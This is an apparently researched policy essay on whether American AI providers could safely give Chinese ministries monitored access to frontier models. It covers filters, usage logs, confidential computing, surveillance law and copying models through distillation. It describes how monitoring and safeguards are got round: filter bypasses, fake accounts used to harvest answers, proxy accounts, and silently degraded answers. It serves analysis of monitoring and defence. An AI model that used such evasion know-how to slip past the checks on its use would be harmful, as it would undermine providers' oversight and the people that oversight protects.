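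Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail closed American ones. The gap may widen if Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models, and ChinaTalk reports that some have begun to keep models closed to make money. A wider gap would matter more to other countries than to the Chinese government, which could still use a closed Chinese model.

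A short calculation shows how much the lag matters. Suppose the usefulness of the best available model doubles every D months, and that the rival's own model is L months behind. Access then adds this share of the best model's usefulness:

1 − 2^(−L/D)

If usefulness doubles every 12 months, access adds 37 per cent at a lag of eight months and 16 per cent at a lag of three. Faster progress raises these figures. If usefulness doubles every six months, access adds 29 per cent at a lag of three months.

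A shorter lag also reduces the gain from stealing the weights. In the earlier theft example, the rival valued the weights at 100 and expected to gain 20 from an attempt, after costs. If their value falls in the same proportion as the value of access, from 37 to 16, the weights are worth 43 and the expected gain drops to about 3. So although the leader has less to offer, the rival's incentive to steal is also much weaker.

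If the rival is only three to eight months behind, the leader also can't satisfy it with the more cautious offer of a model one or two generations old. A general model that is a year old would add almost nothing to what the rival already has.

An API also supplies computing power, which the lag doesn't measure. A Chinese company that uses an American model runs it on American computers, and China is short of advanced chips. Access could therefore remain valuable even if Chinese models caught up. US officials seem to have noticed the same problem with rented chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

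### Beijing's own limits on access

China may soon hold back its own best models too. According to The Straits Times, the Ministry of Commerce led talks in the month up to early July 2026 about limiting foreign access to both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect at all.

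In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a three-tier system. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be kept from public release or restricted to use within China. The official journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion.

Four ChinaTalk writers estimated how Beijing would handle a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three thought the most likely outcome, or one tied for most likely, was a staged release starting with ministries and trusted companies. The fourth thought the state would more likely keep the model to itself. These are informed guesses based on invented scenarios. In either case, Chinese ministries would have a powerful model that Americans couldn't monitor, so they would have much less reason to accept monitored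 access to another.

### What the two governments are discussing

In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a forum where access to frontier models could in principle come up. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. Both describe its purpose as an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither statement mentions one country using the other's models, although "benefits" is broad enough to include it.

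Even the incident channel was vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

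Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

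Bessent said on his return that the agreement on military decisions did not reduce the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he expected the new rules to curtail China's remote access to American chips. Trump and Xi still had to settle import duties and a tariff truce, and were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

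## Monitoring a foreign government's use of a model

If the United States let Chinese ministries use an American model, the company running it would have to police their use. AI companies already police their ordinary customers, and they became stricter in 2026 as their models got better at hacking. Their methods suit customers who also want to prevent misuse and want to keep their accounts. A rival government may want to use the model in ways the provider forbids, and it would have good reasons not to let an American company read its requests.

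### The controls a provider has

The simplest control is a list of approved users. Anthropic shared its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which began with 11 founding partners (including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia) and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

OpenAI takes applications instead. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, gives people who defend computer systems access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. Individuals have to pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Governments can also apply, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that they went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

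Approved users get different permissions depending on their tier. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds specialised hacking models for security tests that a system's owner has authorised. One of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Customers may not resell their access or test a system without its owner's permission.

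Anthropic also divides permissions by subject. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its hacking filters still on. A provider could give a foreign health ministry similar access, letting it use the model for drug design but not for hacking.

Automatic filters screen the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model using its answers. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set these filters cautiously, so at launch the weaker model answered most biology questions, including harmless ones. The switch still happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

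Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the filters and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely prevent such a bypass. It aims to make one so slow and costly to develop that the company can catch the user before they do much harm.

Quotas limit how much a customer can do in a given time. They apply equally to good and bad uses, but they slow any task that needs an enormous number of requests, such as searching a whole country's software for flaws.

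Providers also keep records, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage as an example. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every request and answer on its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose earlier agreements said it would keep nothing. Software searches the records for suspicious patterns. Employees normally cannot read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open exchanges the software has flagged, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By November the rule covered six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though some business customers had a temporary exemption.

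Human review is expensive. If a ministry's staff start 100,000 sessions a day and the filters flag 5 per cent of them, roughly the upper limit that Anthropic gives for Fable 5, the provider would receive 5,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, it would need about 100 full-time reviewers for that one ministry. If ten of the sessions were hostile and the filters caught them all, 499 out of every 500 alerts would still be false. Software would therefore have to sort most of the alerts, and people would review only the worst cases.

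If a reviewer confirms misuse, the provider can lower the customer's quota, remove some permissions or suspend the account.

### When the customer is a government

An identity check could confirm that an applicant was a foreign ministry, but the provider would not know on whose behalf the ministry was working. If an agreement admitted China's health ministry and excluded its army, the army could pass its questions to the health ministry, or to a university or state-owned company with its own account.

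A provider can ban this in the contract, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, but it would struggle to enforce the ban in court. American law gives foreign states broad immunity from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial dealings. Even if a company won its case under that exception, it might be unable to collect money from Beijing. The only penalty the provider could impose by itself is suspending access.

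Suspending a ministry's account would also be a diplomatic incident, so the company might hesitate to do it without asking the US government. Officials might want the account left open so that they could keep watching it, or closed on thin evidence because relations had soured. The US government already has views on who should get access. Just Security mentions reports that the Trump administration resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing.

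RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and how someone excluded from a tier can appeal. It focuses mainly on European allies. A Chinese ministry suspended on secret evidence would be worse off, because the US government would probably hear its appeal.

Making a bypass slow and expensive is a good defence against a criminal who wants quick money, but it is weaker against a state, whose intelligence service can assign a team to the problem for a year.

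A government is in one respect easier to police than a criminal, because it has more to lose. A criminal can abandon an account and open another, but a health ministry that relies on a model for its hospitals would suffer badly if the provider cut it off. The threat of losing access deters misuse only if the people tempted to misuse the model care about the hospitals, and an intelligence service may not even tell the health ministry what it is doing.

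### The same flaw in two power grids

Suppose an energy ministry gives a model the code for the software that runs its electrical substations and asks for a list of security flaws, with the most serious first. The ministry says truthfully that its grid depends on the software. The manufacturer also sells the same software to American utilities.

A defender would send this request, and so would an attacker. That makes it useless as evidence of intent, which a little probability makes clear:

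odds of attack after the request = odds before × (chance that an attacker would send it ÷ chance that a defender would send it).

If both are equally likely to send it, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A provider that initially put the chance of attack at 10 per cent should still put it at 10 per cent.

A request from the ministry for working attack code would be more suspicious, but defenders also write such code to check that a flaw is real and that their repair has closed it. If an attacker is three times as likely to ask for it, the odds that the ministry is an attacker rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. A provider that closed the account at that point would be wrong three times out of four.

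Proof that the ministry had repaired its own grid would not rule out a planned attack either. A ministry planning an attack would have good reason to repair its own substations first, in case the United States used the same flaw to retaliate.

Daybreak's rules would not catch this. They restrict customers to testing systems that they own or have permission to test, and the ministry owns its grid. The danger is that other people run the same software. OpenAI wants to help this kind of customer, and in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* it committed $1 billion to supporting people who protect essential services such as electricity and water, in the United States and abroad. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had also said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Somebody would have to make that decision about a rival state.

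Americans have already disagreed among themselves about a request of this kind. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, as far as it understood, the bypass behind the June export order essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company considered this everyday work for defenders that other public models could also do, but the government thought the bypass was serious enough to bar foreigners from the model.

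A provider can avoid judging intent by sending all such requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but an honest ministry would then lose the help it wanted. The provider could instead require that every flaw the model finds in shared software be reported to the manufacturer and the ministry at the same time. The manufacturer could then release a fix to everyone, and the flaw would soon be of little use to an attacker.

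A flaw may be exploited before it is repaired. According to Just Security, organisations typically take weeks or months to install a repair, whereas a model like Mythos may be able to exploit a new flaw within minutes or hours. The provider could delay its answer until American utilities had installed the repair, but the ministry's grid would stay exposed in the meantime.

### What monitoring has caught so far

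In the clearest known case of a state misusing an American model, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and had the model do most of the work. Just Security noted that the group's hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated and that only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic said it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating the operation's extent. It closed accounts as it identified them, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities.

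This is decent evidence for one part of the argument for access. Because the group ran its operation on a model that Anthropic controlled, Anthropic could see what the group was doing, reconstruct the campaign and stop it. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had records of the operation.

But Anthropic noticed only after the operation had begun, and some of the intrusions had succeeded. Ten days is also a long time now that models can attack new flaws within hours. And the case doesn't show how many operations providers have missed, since those go unreported.

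The group did not use an official government account, and giving Chinese ministries official accounts would not have blocked the route it took. Users have evaded the filters and regional bans on American models. Vetting has also failed. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and professional checks to prevent all misuse. Monitoring seems better at discovering and shortening an operation than at preventing one.

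### What a provider would learn about a ministry

The records that help a provider catch spies would also reveal a great deal about a government that was doing nothing wrong. OpenAI's default logs can contain requests, answers and filter results, and the company generally keeps them for up to 30 days. Uploaded files can remain stored until the customer deletes them. Some customers can choose the region where their content is stored, but this option doesn't cover account details, billing or usage statistics.

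Monitoring can reveal more about a government when it uses an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The record may include, in order, every page the agent opened, every database it searched and every program it ran. That can show how an office works and what its staff were worried about on a particular day.

A finance ministry might use the model to help decide whether to devalue its currency by 15 per cent. An economist asks how food prices, exporters and banks with dollar debts would respond, and uploads figures for the central bank's reserves and a list of each state bank's foreign loans. An AI agent then collects trading data, runs the projections for three possible devaluation dates and drafts the minister's speech.

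The provider's computers now hold the size of the devaluation, its likely date and the names of the banks that might fail. Anyone who saw this in advance could make a lot of money by selling the currency. A foreign government could use it in trade talks, or move its own money before the devaluation.

The economist's work breaks no rules, so no filter would flag it, and under Anthropic's policy no employee would normally read it. The ministry could still worry about a break-in or a secret government order. Deleting the text after 30 days would do little to reassure the ministry, since a planned devaluation is most sensitive during those weeks. Even without the text, a sudden jump in weekend use by the exchange-rate department might be enough to alert a good analyst.

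Chinese officials have already told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. Whoever controls a network can gain power by seeing what others do on it, which political scientists call the panopticon effect. The United States used this power when it searched payment records from the SWIFT banking network after 2001.

### Laws that let Washington ask for the records

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data that it possesses or controls when investigators serve it with a valid order, such as a warrant, even if the data is stored abroad. Storing a ministry's records in Singapore would therefore not protect them if an American company still controlled them. The Act's own procedure for contesting an order that conflicts with foreign law covers only the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States. Britain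 and Australia have such agreements, but China does not.

The CLOUD Act deals mainly with criminal investigations. A foreign ministry would have more to fear from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and has to renew every few years. It allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes and to compel communications and computing companies to help. A special court approves the categories of information and the general procedures each year, but not each target. The company usually has to keep the order secret from its customer.

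A foreign government can be a target under Section 702. The law defines foreign intelligence to include information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs, which could plausibly cover a large currency devaluation. Lawyers might argue about whether Section 702 applies to a particular AI service, but it covers companies that process data for the public over a network, which is roughly what an API does.

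A company's promise to keep no records would protect a ministry against a demand for old ones, because the company cannot hand over what it has deleted. The promise would offer less protection from Section 702, which also lets the US government collect new communications as they arrive.

Private lawsuits can force disclosure too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that The New York Times's copyright suit forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. After Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, the research firm Forrester wrote in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now "adjacent concepts".

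Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies partly because Chinese law can make them share data with the state. Beijing could cite the same concern about American law as a reason not to use Anthropic's models. American law involves more courts and procedures, but these were largely designed to protect people in the United States and would give a Chinese ministry little protection.

### Using a model without showing the provider the request

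A provider has to see how customers use its model in order to police them, and a government customer would rather that nobody saw. Confidential computing might ease this conflict. It protects data while a computer is working on it, whereas ordinary encryption protects data only in storage or on its way across a network. For a request to an AI model, it works roughly like this:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts what is in it with a key that stays inside the chip. The owner of the server and the other programs on it see only scrambled data.
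2. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Changing even one character of the software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed message is called an attestation.
4. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the ministry has agreed to use. If they differ, it sends nothing.
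5. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only software inside the protected area can read it.
6. The model runs there, the software encrypts the answer for the ministry, and it then erases its own copies of both.

Large models run on several graphics processors at once, so the protection has to cover those chips and the connections between them as well.

If everything works, neither the provider's staff nor the company that owns the data centre can read the request. They would have no readable text to hand over under a court order. If the government ordered the provider to add software that secretly copied requests, the fingerprint would change and the ministry's computer would not connect. The ministry could also check that it was getting the agreed model and filters.

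With confidential computing, a provider can still see which customer is connecting, when, how often, and roughly how long the requests and answers are. It also needs to measure use to bill the customer. Confidential computing also doesn't hide what an agent does outside the protected area. If the finance ministry's agent looks up currency prices on a public website, the website's owner can see the visit.

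The protection also depends on what the approved software does. A program that sends a copy of every request to Washington can still have a valid fingerprint, so the ministry needs to inspect the code, or have someone it trusts inspect it, before accepting the fingerprint.

The foreign government also has to trust the chip. The LessWrong essay lists the hardware manufacturer among the parties that users of such services still have to trust, along with network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. The main suppliers, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of hiding a back door in its H20 chip, so they would be unlikely to accept an Nvidia signature as proof that nobody was watching. Academic researchers have also extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by attaching equipment to a server's memory. The building's American owner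 would be best placed to do this.

### How far the technology had got by late 2026

By late 2025, Apple, Google and Meta had all built services that process some AI requests in this way. Anthropic published a paper that year describing how a similar system could work for its own models. *OpenPcc* (2026), a technical paper that proposes an open design, said that Google's system was hard for outsiders to verify because its code was closed and Google offered no copy of the finished program to inspect. It described Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a system anyone could deploy.

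OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), requests and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and customers can verify the hardware's security. The service brings confidential computing to some of the most capable models, but it was still an early trial with no published price (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026).

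Sai Deep Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, described it as an open area of exploration. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates would be especially awkward between rivals. A provider may want to change its filters the day it learns of a new bypass, but each change produces a new fingerprint. A ministry that takes three weeks to inspect new code would have to stop work, keep using the old filters or accept the update without inspecting it.

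### Reporting only the violations

A provider can monitor use of its model without reading everything. The filters can run where the provider's staff can't see the text and report only what looks like misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such systems for business customers in 2026, but the systems differ in who receives the reports.

| Who keeps the text of requests | What the provider's staff see | Difficulty with a rival state |
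|---|---|---|
| The provider, for 30 days | Exchanges that the software flags | The leader's government can demand the records |
| The customer, which also receives the warnings (Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards) | No flagged text | The suspect investigates itself |
| The customer, while the provider gets a short alert (OpenAI's Private Safety Processing) | Type and severity of the suspected misuse | The provider has to act without seeing the evidence |
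| An independent third party | Whatever the third party releases | Both governments have to trust it |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that more than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped design these safeguards. The law limits who can see some of the banks' information, so the banks wanted their own staff to do the reviewing. They can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse over time and sends warnings to the bank.

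Sending warnings to the customer works for a bank, which wants to know if a thief has stolen an employee's password. An intelligence service that received the same warnings would learn which of its requests had triggered them, and could change those requests. A state that controlled the storage might also delete or alter the records before the software checked them, unless the provider kept a fingerprint of each one.

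OpenAI's system would suit a rival state better. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

This would work well in the devaluation example, because nothing the economist did would trigger an alert and so no one at OpenAI would learn about the plan. It would work badly for the power-grid software, because that work would presumably trigger an alert for serious hacking activity whether the ministry meant to defend its own substations or attack American ones. To clear itself, the ministry would have to give OpenAI details of flaws in its own grid, which the US government could compel OpenAI to share.

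OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these privacy protections from a particular customer for some models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read content that its filters flag. But it first notifies the customer in writing, which would give a spy agency time to stop.

An independent body could hold the records instead, and open them only when an alert met conditions both governments had agreed on. The body might hold half of the decryption key and the provider the other half, so neither could read the records alone. If an American company neither possessed the records nor controlled the key, a CLOUD Act order to that company would produce very little. The body would have to be outside the reach of both governments and able to decide within hours whether to open the records, since a hacking operation may take no longer than that.

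Beijing would probably want a veto over opening a Chinese ministry's records, and Washington would probably refuse because China could use it to block any investigation. Even an impartial reviewer who read all of the energy ministry's requests would not know what the ministry planned to do with the flaws.

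## How much of a model can be copied from its answers

Filters and records can limit what a customer does with a model, but the customer keeps the answers. A government that saved enough of them could use them to train its own model, which no American company could monitor or switch off. If that model were nearly as capable as the original, keeping the original's weights on American computers would protect much less than it seems to.

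### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The process has four steps:

1. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the answers.
2. It takes a student whose weights it holds and which has already learned language and general facts from ordinary text.
3. It adjusts the student's weights so that each token (word piece) of the teacher's answers becomes more probable.
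4. It tests the student on new questions and compares its score with the teacher's, and with its own score before the training.

The third step reduces a quantity called the loss, added up over all the tokens in an answer:

loss = −Σ log p(next token, given the question and the answer so far).

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7.

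A company that distils its own model also sees the probability the teacher gave to every token the teacher did not choose, and the student learns a lot from these probabilities. Distillation through an API loses that information, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, but it is simple and works with any model that returns text.

The student produces similar answers with its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's, and it can be much smaller than the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised the method in 2015 as a way for a company to shrink its own models.

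Research on extracting the weights themselves has had narrower success. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues made near-perfect copies of some simple prediction models hosted by companies such as Amazon, by sending enough queries to solve for the models' parameters. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI language models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. The method did not recover the earlier layers, and the last layer of a model with trillions of weights holds roughly 0.1% of them, so imitation is the more serious risk for a frontier model.

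### How much a student gains

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 examples, mostly written with the help of its own large reasoning model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which is about 20 times as large. The same starting model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

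A team led from Stanford used far less data. Training on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model, raised another 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same competition from 27 to 50 per cent. So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, and probably taught it to use what it already knew.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model between 3 and 85 times to solve a problem. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters did not clearly benefit from the better answers. Adjusting more of its parameters hardly helped, whereas a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

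A student model can sometimes outperform a teacher with more parameters. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 per cent on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8. The teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes the result less surprising. The teacher was also an open-weight model, so the researchers could see its probabilities as well as its text.

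Student models seem to improve more with stronger teachers. In *ForkLeft* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student gained 2.9 percentage points across ten tests from the weakest teacher and 4.9 from the strongest, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. If that holds at larger scales, a rival trying to copy American models would get more from the newest one than from an old one.

Very small student models remain weak after distillation. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to improve a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The student's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose by 39 per cent, but only from 11.4 to about 15.8. The student also wrote 74 per cent more text per problem, so part of the improvement required more computing each time someone used it.

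These experiments involve models far smaller than frontier ones, and mostly problems with a checkable answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation brings significant gains in coding, data analysis, reasoning and the use of software tools, though it gives no scores. It also found that a distilled model lacks the teacher's safeguards and can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the copied answers hardly mention them, because general reasoning carries over.

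Abilities copy well when they leave a full record in text, such as the steps of a proof or the sequence of commands an agent used to fix a program. Broad knowledge has to come mainly from the student's original training. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Distillation can shorten a rival's research, but the rival still needs chips to train a large student, let it practise on new problems and run it for many users. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times.

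### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to The News International.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which helps a developer train its own model by trial and error. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its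 release.

Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in June, when it told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges and accused seven Chinese developers in all, publishing counts for five of them.

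| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Coding |

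The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

An exchange with Claude is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic believes that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Z.AI used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much these companies used Claude than of how much they copied.

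SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American think tank, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts. It adds that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation is the cause, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances.

The US government went further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said Beijing probably knew about it. Some of their details are doubtful. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have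 used them for later versions, but neither was out during the period the agencies gave.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate. The dispute is about using false accounts to take answers from a company that forbids it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of September.

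Washington was slow to punish anyone. In April the White House promised to share information with companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) mocked this as a commitment to think about acting. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any developer over distillation.

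### Why a quota does not prevent copying

Suppose a rival could train a useful student model with 10 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. That is fewer exchanges than Anthropic attributes to MiniMax in its February report.

Now suppose an agreement lets a million Chinese officials use an American model, and each draws 10,000 tokens a day. That might cover a few long documents and some questions about them. Together they would use

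1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tokens a day.

The whole collection of 10 billion tokens would fit into one day's ordinary use. If 1 per cent of that traffic went to people gathering training data, they would have 10 billion tokens in 100 days. To keep the total below 10 billion over a year, the provider would have to limit each official to 27 tokens a day, or about 20 English words.

A provider can look for suspicious patterns instead. Anthropic says the usual signs are an enormous volume of prompts on a few subjects and thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. But a government with legitimate access wouldn't need to send unusual prompts. It could save the answers its officials received during their normal work and later train a model on them where the provider couldn't see. A contract could forbid this, but the provider would have trouble proving a breach.

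The tasks officials give the model matter more than the number of tokens they use. A frontier developer would learn little from a million translated letters, but might learn a lot from a much smaller number of hard programming tasks with the model's reasoning attached. A service limited to health records or translation would therefore leak less than a general one with the same quota, but would also be less useful to the rival.

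### What the defences achieve and cost

The simplest defence against copying is to show users less of what the model writes. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The summary is less useful for training another model, but it also makes it harder for an honest user to check how Claude reached its answer. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models still gained from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide.

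Allouah and colleagues also measured two ways of altering the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher away from words that would most improve a student. Their own method, Product of Experts, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

p(token) ∝ p(teacher)^(1−γ) × p(small model)^γ.

The number γ sets how much weight the small model gets. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90 per cent while the small model gives it 30 per cent. With γ at 0.65, the first token's probability falls to about 55 per cent. The answer moves towards what the small model would have written, so a student has less to learn from it.

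Both methods were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. One method trained the student equally on every answer, while the other gave more weight to the most useful ones.

| Defence | Teacher's score | Student that learns equally | Student that learns selectively | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
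| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

The defences lowered accuracy by 5 or 6 points for honest users and by only 5 to 7 points for the selective student. On harder problems from a set called MATH, the student's score fell from 15 to 13 per cent with either defence, and answers took between 2.3 and 3.9 times as long. Allouah and colleagues think even these results overstate how well the defences work, because a real copier could do more than choose among answers it already had.

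The three security agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but those wrongly suspected get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic has already had to apologise for silently limiting Fable 5 in this way. If a Chinese hospital were given worse medical advice, without being told, because its traffic looked suspicious, the Chinese government would have good reason to regard the whole service as sabotage.

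Blocking an ability altogether works better. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. One provider's defences can push a copier towards its competitors, so any formal agreement would need common standards for all providers.

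### Licensed access compared with a leaky ban

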